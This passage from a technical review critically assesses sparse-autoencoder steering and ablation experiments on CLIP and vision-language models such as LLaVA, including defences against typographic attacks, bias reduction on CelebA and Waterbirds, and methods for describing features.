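Features with similar scores can behave differently. A "tree" feature led to words for trees, while an "apache" feature led to words connected with helicopters, such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". Another feature never led consistently to a single word. Its top ten included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but also "mouse" and "rings", and the researchers suspect that the vocabulary had no word for what it represents.

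The score doesn't depend on what the promoted words mean. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms equally. Joseph and colleagues suggest also measuring the average distance of the promoted words from the mean of all the word vectors. They say this is justified when the word vectors are spread evenly over a unit sphere, but then the mean is at the centre and every word is at distance 1 from it, so every feature would get the same result. The length of the probability-weighted average of the promoted word vectors would work better. It is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction and about 0.71 for two equally likely words whose vectors are at right angles.

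They also compared features with neurons, here the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Steering 12,288 features, a quarter of the total, reached about 550 of the 5,000 words (11%), while steering 192 neurons, also a quarter, reached about 50 (1%). That is between 4 and 5 words per 100 features and about 26 per 100 neurons. The researchers note that similar shares of neurons and features were steerable, so the SAE's advantage comes from having many more directions to steer.

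The SAE still has a real advantage over neurons for someone who wants to control CLIP. Even if every remaining neuron had reached new words at the same rate, the neurons would have reached only about 200 words in total. But the researchers didn't steer 12,288 random directions for comparison, which they would have needed to do to show that the SAE's directions are special.

### What a strength of 150 can show

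After layer 11, CLIP only normalises the CLS vector, projects it linearly and compares its direction with those of the word vectors. Clamping an inactive feature at 150 adds 150 units of its decoder direction $d_j$. If the original vector has length 15, the edited vector lies within 6 degrees of $d_j$, whatever the image showed. Clamping at a higher value can barely change the edited vector's direction, which probably explains why Joseph and colleagues saw no additional effect above 150.

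At this strength, the experiment mostly measures which words CLIP's output stage associates with the bare decoder direction. An experimenter could get nearly the same result from the weights alone, by passing $d_j$ through the normalisation and the projection. This result is useful for naming features and for finding ones that can control the output, but it provides little evidence about whether CLIP relies on the feature in an ordinary photograph.

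Plotting the score against steering strength is more informative than reporting only the score at the greatest strength, and the researchers plot a few such curves. If a feature has most of its effect at values that occur in real images, steering it is much closer to what CLIP normally does. A feature that must be raised to ten times its highest natural value to have that effect may play no part in CLIP's normal behavior.

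### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues tested whether CLIP relies on misleading cues by using zero ablation, which keeps the edit within a more natural range. In CelebA, CLIP had to label portraits as male or female, and the misleading cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, it had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and the cue was the background.

Each dataset has four groups, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four. If CLIP uses blond hair as evidence that someone is a woman, it will tend to mislabel blond men, and removing the hair features should help that group most.

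The researchers selected features with the group comparison described earlier and zeroed the whole selected set in one layer at a time. They had two rules for choosing the selection threshold. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. A relaxed rule favoured the worst group and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 4% in the others. These are the best test results for each:

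| Dataset and rule | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no edit | – | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA, strict | 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, no edit | – | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 70.07% | 36.60% |

The strict rule's gain on CelebA is small enough that it could be due to chance. All the worst-group percentages for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the group almost certainly has 180 photographs. The edit raised the number of correct labels from 140 to 146. If it corrected six labels and introduced no errors, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and introduced two errors, that probability would be 11%. The relaxed rule added 16 correct labels, which is much harder to explain by chance.

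The Waterbirds percentages fit a worst group of 642 photographs, of which CLIP classified 14 more correctly under the strict rule and 91 more under the relaxed rule. Even at 36.6%, CLIP did worse on this group than random guessing, which would get about half right because there are only two possible labels. The features that the researchers removed carried some of the background's influence, but most of it evidently remained.

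The paper's main Waterbirds table lists 71.95% overall accuracy and 24.61% worst-group accuracy in the same row for layer 2, but no single SAE achieved both improvements. According to the full results in the appendix, the 71.95% came from a TopK SAE that lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%, and the 24.61% came from a ReLU SAE with 68.99% overall accuracy.

### The controls and the choice of the best result

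Joseph and colleagues repeated the tests with random SAE features and with neurons selected by the same rule. On CelebA under the strict rule, worst-group accuracy was 77.78% with random features for every layer and SAE, and ranged from 77.22% to 78.89% with neurons. Under the relaxed rule, the best neuron result was 80.56%, compared with 86.67% for the selected SAE features.

These controls give the hair result limited support. Only about 1% of the dictionary is active on a typical patch, so most random features are inactive in any given photograph, and setting them to zero does nothing. Accuracy that stays exactly the same suggests that many of these edits barely changed the activation vectors. The controls therefore don't rule out that a comparable disturbance would have helped by accident. The one clear exception was on Waterbirds, where removing random features in layer 2 reduced overall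 accuracy to 64.2%.

The neuron control on Waterbirds is even harder to interpret. Accuracy matched the unedited model's to two decimal places in all 12 layers, under both rules. The validation search probably found no useful threshold and ended with one that selected no neurons, or none that affected accuracy. This is evidence that the selection method doesn't work on neurons, but CLIP's neurons may still contain information about backgrounds.

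The choice of layer and SAE also matters. The researchers tuned the thresholds on validation images, but the headline figures are the best of many test results. For CelebA, there were 58 combinations of layer and SAE under the strict rule. Their median worst-group accuracy was 78.89%, a gain of two correctly classified photographs, compared with six for the best combination. An experimenter who fixed the layer and SAE in advance should expect a gain closer to two.

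Still, the pattern across the 58 combinations is quite convincing. Worst-group accuracy rose in 40, stayed the same in 18 and never fell. The tests aren't independent, because they all use the same photographs, but a lucky choice of layer wouldn't produce this pattern. On Waterbirds, the strict rule raised worst-group accuracy in 5 of 36 combinations and lowered it in 2. All five improvements came from the same ReLU SAE. SAEs trained on Waterbirds made no difference under the strict rule.

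The CelebA experiment gives reasonable evidence that CLIP uses hair colour to classify gender, and that the selected features together carry part of the hair colour information.

### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack can make CLIP classify a picture of a cat as a goose by adding the word "Goose" to it. As a defence, Joseph and colleagues removed the 495 text features mentioned earlier from CLIP's last layer. They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023).

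Defense-Prefix trains one extra token and inserts it before the class name in the text prompt, leaving CLIP's weights and image encoder unchanged. The other defence works in the image encoder, so an experimenter can use both at once. Joseph and colleagues tested them on three collections of attacked photographs: RTA-100, PAINT and Disentangling, a set from Materzyńska and colleagues. The table gives the share of objects that CLIP labelled correctly.

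| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 495 features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. That loss is worth accepting for anyone worried about attacks, particularly on Disentangling, where accuracy rose by 25 points.

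The abstract claims state-of-the-art performance. Feature removal alone achieved this only on PAINT, where it scored 0.67 against 0.66. Later results on PAINT are consistent with a test set of 110 photographs, so the difference was probably one photograph. Defense-Prefix did better on the other two sets. The claim is better supported for the combined defence, which was clearly best on Disentangling and at least matched the best single defence on the other sets.

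Joseph and colleagues report no random or neuron controls for this test. Because they edited the last layer, the experiment shows only that they found directions in CLIP's output that carry the influence of written words, not how that influence reaches the output.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated that earlier stage in *Dyslexify*. They trained linear classifiers on the CLS token at every layer and found that information about the written word appears rather abruptly in the second half of the network, while information about the object builds up gradually. A small number of attention heads add the information about the word to the CLS token. Their defence ranks the heads by how strongly they attend to text patches and switches them off one by one. It keeps a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on attacked images, and stops once accuracy on clean images has fallen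 by 1 percentage point.

On a large CLIP model, this method did better than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% vs. 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% vs. 71.8%), but much worse on Disentangling (60.6% vs. 82.8%).

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They train a sparse dictionary on the outputs of individual attention heads and use its features to identify the heads that read text. They then edit the heads rather than the features, redirecting the CLS token's attention away from the image patches. One version selects heads whose features fire on visually unrelated pictures, which suggests that only text connects the pictures. The other version measures how much the text patches contribute to the features. The results below are averages over five CLIP models.

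| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 63.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, unrelated pictures | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, text patches | 81.1% | 70.8% | 71.6% | 75.8% |

Liu and colleagues left out the SAE defence because of problems with code availability. They describe its performance as comparable to Defense-Prefix and suggest that SAE steering reaches a ceiling unless researchers also identify the components responsible. One set of results on one small model is weak evidence for a ceiling. But head suppression now outperforms Defense-Prefix on all three sets, so the 2025 claim to the state of the art looks doubtful. The results in the two tables aren't directly comparable because they come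 from different CLIP models, whose accuracy differed considerably before any defence was applied.

### Amplifying every active feature

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), which amplifies every SAE feature that is active on the image instead of removing features. Training the SAE requires no labels, and VS2 adds less than 0.1% to the computation needed to run CLIP.

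VS2 uses a TopK SAE on the CLS token of the final layer. It encodes the vector $x$ into feature values $f$, multiplies all of them by a factor $\gamma$ greater than 1, and decodes both the original and the amplified values. The difference between the two reconstructions is the steering vector:

$$v = (W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\gamma f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}) - (W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}) = (\gamma - 1)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} f$$

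VS2 adds $\lambda v$ to $x$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and rescales the result to the original length of $x$.

Accuracy improved on all nine datasets that Chatzoudis and colleagues tested, using SAEs trained on unlabelled images from each dataset. The largest gain was 4.12 percentage points, from 63.96% to 68.08% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The gain was about 1 point on CUB-200, the bird photographs that Stevens and colleagues used, and 0.48 points on Food101.

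It would be natural to conclude that the SAE found useful features and that strengthening them helped. The algebra suggests a different explanation. Since $x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + e$, the sum of all the active features is

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}} f = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - e$$

Writing $\alpha$ for $\lambda(\gamma - 1)$, the steered vector before rescaling is

$$x + \lambda v = x + \alpha(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - e) = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + (1 + \alpha)(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) - \alpha e$$

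If the reconstruction error $e$ is small, the individual features drop out of the formula, and VS2 simply moves the vector away from $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, the SAE's centre, which is initialised to the average activation vector. On CIFAR-100 the best settings were $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, so $\alpha = 1.05$ and VS2 roughly doubles the vector's distance from the centre. Chatzoudis and colleagues derive the same result and call it "centroid-deviation steering".

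A further step shows why this can improve classification. Suppose the score of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot x$, ignoring the layer normalisation that comes first. If we leave out $e$ and divide by $1 + \alpha$, which doesn't change the ranking of the classes, the steered score is

$$w_c \cdot x - \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha}\, w_c \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

VS2 therefore subtracts from each class about half the score that CLIP gives it at the centre. Classes that CLIP tends to favour for every image lose the most. For example, a photograph of a tractor might score 5.2 for "lawn mower" and 5.0 for "tractor". If the scores at the centre are 4 for "lawn mower" and 3 for "tractor", subtracting half of those leaves "tractor" ahead, with 3.5 against 3.2. The correction is the same for every image, so it doesn't depend on finding wheels or an engine.

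The gains by class are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, mostly because fewer were labeled "lawn mower", while accuracy on some other classes fell. Chatzoudis and colleagues compare VS2 with several alternatives, but not with the obvious control of moving each vector away from the dataset's mean without an SAE.

They tried 13 combinations of dictionary width and sparsity, and accuracy stayed between 64.1% and 64.6%. The steering vectors from these SAEs were sometimes very different, with average cosine similarities as low as 0.14, so the gain doesn't require a particular set of features. The low similarities are also a reason not to take the simple formula too literally. If all the SAEs had the same centre and reconstructed the vectors well, their steering vectors would be nearly parallel, so the centres or the reconstruction errors must differ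 considerably.

The reconstruction error can greatly reduce accuracy. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the CLS vector with its reconstruction, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 56.6% to 36.3%. VS2 avoids most of this loss by keeping $x$ and adding to it, but the term $-\alpha e$ remains. When they trained a single SAE on three of the datasets together and applied it to all nine, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.6% on aircraft photographs and from 51.8% to 45.8% on SUN, a set of scene photographs. They recommend skipping the edit whenever the reconstruction is poor. This prevented nearly all of these losses, mainly by leaving most of the affected images unedited.

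In another test, setting all the most active features to zero reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 1.7%. The paper presents this as confirmation that the features are essential for classification. But in a TopK SAE only the top k features are active, so this removes everything the SAE represents about the image. Any dictionary that reconstructs the vector well would give a similar result, even if its features made no sense individually.

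A variant called VS2++ tries to amplify only useful features. It retrieves similar images from the training set and divides them by label, then steers towards the average feature values of one group and away from those of the other. When it used the true labels of the retrieved images, accuracy rose by as much as 21.44 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret this as the gain that better feature selection could bring. Yet the same procedure on raw CLIP vectors, without an SAE, reached 84.1%, compared with 85.4% for VS2++. On Tiny-ImageNet with the smaller model, the raw vectors gave the better result, 80.4% against 73.3%. Most of the gain evidently comes from the retrieved images and their labels.

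### Removing the features typical of a class

To test whether CLIP needs certain features to recognise a class, an experimenter has to remove those features and leave others in place. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, using an SAE called PatchSAE. PatchSAE has 49,152 features and covers both the patch tokens and the CLS token in layer 11 of 12, so one transformer layer follows the edit.

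For each class, the researchers ranked features by the number of patches each was active on across the training images. They then removed the top k features, or kept only those, and measured CLIP's accuracy without a trained head. As comparisons, they used the same number of random features and the features most often active across the whole dataset.

Removing the features typical of a class sharply reduced accuracy, and the loss grew as more were removed. Removing random features or features common to the whole dataset made little difference until many were removed. The common features are the more useful comparison because they are active on many images by definition, while random features are usually inactive, as in the CelebA test. CLIP could lose the common features and still classify well, so removing active features doesn't by itself explain the drop in accuracy from removing class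 features.

This is good evidence that much of what CLIP uses to recognise a class passes through features that often fire on that class. However, the evidence is about sets of features, which Lim and colleagues selected using the labels. This selection is a bigger problem when the experiment keeps only the top features. The mask for a photograph of a goldfish then keeps the features typical of goldfish and deletes those typical of other classes, so the mask itself contains information about the correct class. High accuracy in that condition doesn't show that CLIP could classify images with so few features if the labels weren't used to choose them.

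Lim and colleagues say in a footnote that they add the reconstruction error back, but their results suggest that the experiment dropped it. With the error added back, keeping every feature would have reproduced the original vector exactly, and accuracy would have stayed at 68.25% instead of falling to 64.82%. Removing every feature gave 0.1%, which is what a model scores on 1,000 equally common classes if it gives every image the same label. The fair baseline for the ablations is therefore 64.82%, since 3.4 points were lost before anyone removed a feature.

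Lim and colleagues also used the features to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding trainable tokens to its image and text encoders. On the training classes of Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, adaptation raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, but the most active features for each class hardly changed. On average, about 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 went from low to high activity. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was the main exception, with about 4 newly prominent features per class.

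They conclude that adaptation mostly gives existing features new links to the classes. The SAE was trained on the unadapted model, so it could miss concepts that appear only after adaptation, but an SAE trained on an ImageNet-adapted model gave consistent results in the masking test. The finding also fits how CLIP assigns labels. Near the output, a feature's contribution to a class depends on the dot product of its decoder direction and the class's text vector, which MaPLe changes. Removing a feature from a photograph can therefore affect the label differently after adaptation, even if the image encoder represents the flower almost identically.

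## Measuring changes in captions and answers

Editing a feature in a vision-language model can change the caption it writes for an image or its answer to a question about the image. A sentence has no single logit to compare, so the experimenter has to choose how to score it.

### From image vectors to words

LLaVA, the model in most of these experiments, has three parts. An image encoder, usually CLIP's, turns the picture into patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 has 576, one for each square of a 24 by 24 grid. A small network called the projector then converts each vector to the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the user's question, and writes the answer one word at a time.

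Let $v_1, \dots, v_N$ be the patch vectors, $P$ the projector, $q$ the question and $w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}$ the words written so far. The language model computes the probability of the next word as

$$p\left(w_k \mid P(v_1), \dots, P(v_N),\; q,\; w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}\right)$$

An edit inside the image encoder changes only the vectors $v_i$. The question and all the weights stay the same, so the edit can affect the answer only through what the encoder passes on about the image. An edit inside the language model, however, can make a word more likely without changing how the model represents the image.

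The language model also influences how the answer changes, because a change early in the text can alter everything after it. The model may mention a keyboard partly because it has just written "laptop", so removing the laptop feature can also remove the keyboard from the caption, even if the edit doesn't affect the keyboard's patches.

An experimenter can measure the effect of an edit by scoring a fixed sentence, such as the original caption, before and after the edit. If the edit lowers the probability of "dog" after "A photo of a" from 0.6 to 0.2, the log-probability of that word changes by $\ln(0.2/0.6)$, or about −1.1. The log-probabilities of the other words show whether the rest of the caption also became less likely. When the model writes freely, it should always choose the most probable word, because random sampling can produce different captions on two runs with the same unedited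 image.

### Four ways to score a caption

The simplest measure is whether the caption mentions the target concept. However, a search for "dog" misses "puppy" and matches "there is no dog". It also matches a caption that only repeats the word "dog".

Text similarity gives partial credit for near misses, such as "foot" when the target label is "heel". A separate model converts the answer and the label into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity. Unrelated texts often have a positive similarity too, so a rise of 0.05 means little unless the experimenter knows what wrong and correct answers typically score.

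A judge model is another language model that reads the captions, sometimes along with the picture, and grades them according to written instructions. It can handle synonyms and negation, but it can misread the picture, and small changes to the instructions can change the grades. People should grade a sample of the captions to check how often the judge is right.

These three measures mainly test the target effect. To test for side effects, the experimenter needs to measure how much of the rest of the caption remains, for instance as the share of other objects that the model still mentions. As with segmentation maps, this share is useful only alongside a measure of the target effect. Captions also omit things for incidental reasons. Asking the unedited model the same question in slightly different words shows how often this happens without an edit.

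### Making LLaVA describe something absent

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests whether increasing one CLIP feature's activation can add a concept to LLaVA's answers. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on tokens from layer 22 of a large CLIP model, then clamped one feature at the same value on every token.

In one example, they gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. At first the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they raised the value of a "pencil" feature, attributes of pencils began to appear, and at the highest values the poem was only about pencils. They also lowered feature values below zero to remove objects. For a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it kept describing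 the board and the strawberries.

In a larger test, the researchers asked LLaVA to say in exactly one word what was in the image, with and without one feature clamped at 100. They measured the CLIP similarity between each answer and the 16 images that activate the feature most. They tested 1,000 features on the white image and 10 features on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
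|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, ImageNet pictures scored 0.283 on average with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. On the white image, steering raised the answers' score from 0.212 to 0.259, or from 28% to 76% of the way between these two reference points. The paper reports a gain of about 22% "when considering the range", but that is the increase as a share of the starting score. As a share of the range, the gain is 48%, so the paper understates it.

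The steered answers clearly match the features better, but the researchers don't report steering with random directions or mismatched features. The unsteered answer to a white image is probably a word like "white" or "blank", which resembles few photographs, so any edit that made LLaVA name a concrete object might have raised the score a little. This is less of a concern in the test on real photographs, where the unsteered answers presumably already name objects. The tested features were also the first ones in a Matryoshka SAE and, as noted earlier, may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

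Two details of the edit limit what it shows about the ViT. The SAE sits where the vectors leave the image encoder, so only the projector and the language model process the change. The method also drops the SAE's reconstruction error. Similar SAEs trained on CLS tokens from the same layer explained about 77% of the variance. If the steering SAE was comparable, LLaVA lost a good deal of other information about the picture with every edit. Passing the vectors through the SAE without editing them, as in the aircraft experiment, would show how much this loss alone changes the answers.

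### A clear name says little about steering

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the interpretability of every feature in an SAE trained with nearly the same setup. They named the features with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's values on a set of images with how well CLIP matches each word in a list to those images. The best-matching word becomes the feature's name, and the strength of that match is the interpretability score.

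The steerability score is the text similarity between a feature's name and the one-word answer LLaVA gives for a white image when that feature is set to a fixed high value. Joseph and colleagues' steerability instead measures how far CLIP's word probabilities move, whatever the words are, so a feature can score high on it without producing its own name or something close to it.

Kulkarni and colleagues called a score high if it was above the average for all features:

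| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

They emphasise that only 18.84% of the features score high on both, but that share depends heavily on the cutoff. It rose to 29.14% when they lowered the steerability cutoff from the average (0.232) to the average for CLIP's own neurons (0.173).

In the table, 38.71% of the features have high interpretability and 43.87% have high steerability. If the two properties were unrelated, 17.0% of the features would have both, which is close to the actual 18.84%. At the lower cutoff, the expected share is 28.1% and the actual share is 29.14%. A feature's interpretability score therefore barely helps predict whether LLaVA will produce its name. This is surprising, because a wrong name should lower both scores and so make them look related.

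Their proposed remedy, the concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE), discards the features with the lowest combined scores, keeps 30,000, and adds about 2,200 new ones. The researchers train each new feature to fire on a named concept that the remaining features lack, and train its decoder direction so that the concept can be read back from the reconstruction. Average steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The scores for each group show where this gain came from:

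| Features | Steerability on a white image |
|---|---|
| Discarded | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.252 |
| Newly added | 0.219 |
| Whole CB-SAE | 0.250 |

All of the gain in average steerability comes from discarding features. Kulkarni and colleagues chose which features to keep partly by their steerability, so the average had to rise. The new features, which had the harder concepts to learn, lowered it slightly, but they are still useful to someone who needs a concept that the original SAE lacks. The rise in the average isn't evidence that training made any feature steer better.

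A concept's steerability in LLaVA was almost unrelated to its steerability in UnCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP's vectors. The correlation was only 0.06 across the 1,329 concepts that both CB-SAEs had learned. The two systems use different CLIP models and different layers, so the features compared were not identical. Even so, successfully steering a concept in one system is poor evidence that steering it will work in another.

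### Swapping labels in Sparse CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoided using an SAE by training a CLIP model whose output is sparse. They widened the output to 55,296 values and put it through a ReLU. After ordinary CLIP training, about 340 of these values were active on a typical ImageNet picture. They connected this encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B through a small adapter. The adapter takes the sparse values directly as input, so editing them leaves no reconstruction error to keep or drop.

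The text encoder produces the same kind of sparse values, which makes it easy to find features for a concept. To find the "dog" features, an experimenter passes that word through the encoder and takes the features with the highest values.

Qin and colleagues used this to swap labels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they set the top features of the correct label to zero and raised the top features of another label chosen at random. They then asked the model for the main subject and measured how similar the text of its answer was to each label. They had asked for short answers, so they counted abnormally long ones to check for damage.

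The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Stronger edits had a larger effect but also damaged more answers, especially when they changed many features. The best compromise was to change one or two features and set the new ones to 2.0. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no success rate.

Choosing the new label at random is a good design because a model can't score well by drifting towards a few common answers. However, each edit both removes one concept and adds another. A short answer has room for only one subject, so "cat" may replace "dog" because the cat features are strong, even if zeroing the dog features did little. The results give some reason to suspect this, since similarity to the old label fell further as the researchers raised the *new* features. Separate runs with only the removal and only the addition would show what each does.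 The check for damage also misses short answers that make no sense.

These findings apply to a model that Qin and colleagues trained to be sparse, and they acknowledge that the findings don't transfer directly to an ordinary CLIP encoder.

### Asking a model to describe a feature

In the experiments so far, the researchers started with a name or example images for each feature and checked whether the model's answer matched. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead used the model's answer as the feature's name. They gave a vision-language model a white image, added one feature's decoder direction to every token in the image encoder, and asked for a one-sentence description of the "highlighted element".

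Their main experiments used Gemma 3, whose image encoder is a ViT called SigLIP, and InternVL3. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of each encoder and chose the steering strength on a validation set of 500 features. The second half of each encoder processes the change before it reaches the language model, so these experiments test far more of the encoder than the LLaVA experiment did.

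A fluent description can still be wrong, so the researchers checked each one by generating new pictures. They gave the description to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and ran the resulting pictures through the unedited encoder. If the description is accurate, the feature should fire on them. Let $G_j$ be the $N$ pictures generated for feature $j$, and $s_j(I)$ the feature's average value over the patches of picture $I$. The synthetic activation score is

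$$A_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{I \in G_j} s_j(I)$$

This score has no upper limit and depends on the scale of the feature values. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs only their order. It is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more strongly than a random ImageNet picture does:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(s_j(I^+) > s_j(I^-)\right)$$

where $I^+$ is a generated picture, $I^-$ is a random one, and a tie counts as half. Suppose that two generated pictures have values of 0.6 and 0.1, and two random ones have 0.2 and 0. The generated picture wins in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A useless description should give about 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

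For 1,000 features of Gemma's middle layer, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure with two controls, replacing the feature's direction with either a random vector of the same length or the direction of a different, randomly chosen SAE feature. They tested each resulting description against the original feature. The table also gives the CLIP similarity between the description and the regions of real images where the feature fires.

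| Direction added | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

This is strong evidence that the descriptions depend on which feature the researchers added. If the prompt or the general disturbance had produced them, the controls would have done about as well. The second control is especially useful because it shows that descriptions fit their own features better than others from the same dictionary.

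The controls scored 0.44, slightly below 0.5, perhaps because the SAE learned its features from ImageNet and those features fire a little more readily on ImageNet pictures than on generated ones. Either way, 0.44 is a better baseline here than 0.5. An AUROC of 0.691 is moderate, so many descriptions must be wrong or incomplete, and a minority of features with large values could account for much of the average synthetic activation. CLIP similarity hardly separates real features from random vectors, so a study that reported only this measure could easily have missed the effect.

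Ferrando and colleagues also ran the prompt on the white image without any edit. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described blank white space. The 27-billion-parameter version, which they used for their main results, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". The prompt implies that the image contains something, and the largest model apparently produced a description of content that wasn't there.

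Without this run, an experimenter who added a feature and got a description of a bird would naturally conclude that the feature represents birds, even though the edit might have been too weak to do anything. Every steering experiment with text output therefore needs a no-edit run with the same model, image and prompt, and any steered description that resembles the unedited one is suspect. The invented bird doesn't undermine the results in the table, because an answer that ignored the edit would fit a feature no better than its control. Larger language models also gave better descriptions overall.

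### Backgrounds mislabelled as animals

Researchers usually name a feature by showing a model the images that activate it most. Ferrando and colleagues found that the resulting label can be the name of an animal when the feature represents the background. For one feature, the top images produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

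To count such cases, the researchers took the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the patches where the feature fires. They measured the match as the IoU between those patches and the region that a segmentation model marked for the description. Gemma 3 then sorted the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other". The table shows how many of the 300 features had a description sorted as background under steering and as animal under another method. The labelling model received only the active patches in the masked version, and the whole picture with the active patches highlighted in the heatmap version.

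| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top images, masked | 23 | 19 |
| Top images, heatmap | 125 | 125 |
| Top images plus steering, masked | 12 | 13 |
| Top images plus steering, heatmap | 116 | 117 |

(The paper prints 47.7% for one of the two counts of 125, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%.)

The gap between masks and heatmaps suggests that the labelling model tends to name the animal whenever it is visible, even if the highlighting is on the branches. Hiding the rest of the picture removes most of the problem without any steering. Steering scores zero in this comparison only because the table counts features that steering had labelled as background. The 300 features are the most extreme cases, so we can't use 125 out of 300 to estimate how common the mistake is across the dictionary.

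The generated-picture test may miss this mistake. A picture generated from the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" contains a branch, so it should activate a branch feature even though the label is misleading. This may be part of why heatmap labels reached a higher AUROC than masked ones across the whole dictionary (0.791 against 0.723). A better test would generate some pictures with only the bird and others with only the branch.

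Top images did better than steering on AUROC overall, and combining them worked best. In the combined method, the researchers added the feature to its own top images before asking for a description. With masked images, this raised AUROC on the 1,000 features from 0.740 for top images alone to 0.806. The combined method is a sensible way to name features, though the names then depend partly on correlation.

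### Edits inside the language model

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, edited image tokens after the projector, using an SAE that other researchers had trained on text. Such SAEs already have labelled features, so there is no need to name visual ones. But they ordinarily describe image tokens badly, at least in a language model's early layers. The paper's method, VISTA, therefore trains the projector with an extra penalty, the text SAE's squared error in reconstructing the image tokens. The image encoder and the language model don't change.

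To remove a cat from a caption, they subtracted the text SAE's "cat" direction from the tokens covering the cat, and to replace it with a dog, they also added the "dog" direction there. They tested both edits on 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and a judge model graded the new captions. A caption got 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it succeeded but the caption also contained new details that weren't in the picture, and 2 if it succeeded without them.

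The table shows how many captions received each grade. Both comparison methods edit CLIP's image encoder. One uses the clamping method from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* on all patches, and the other uses PatchSAE, from Lim and colleagues, on only the object's patches.

| Method | Encoder | Removal (2 / 1 / 0) | Replacement (2 / 1 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
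| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| VISTA without the SAE penalty | DINOv2 | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| Clamping on all patches | CLIP | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

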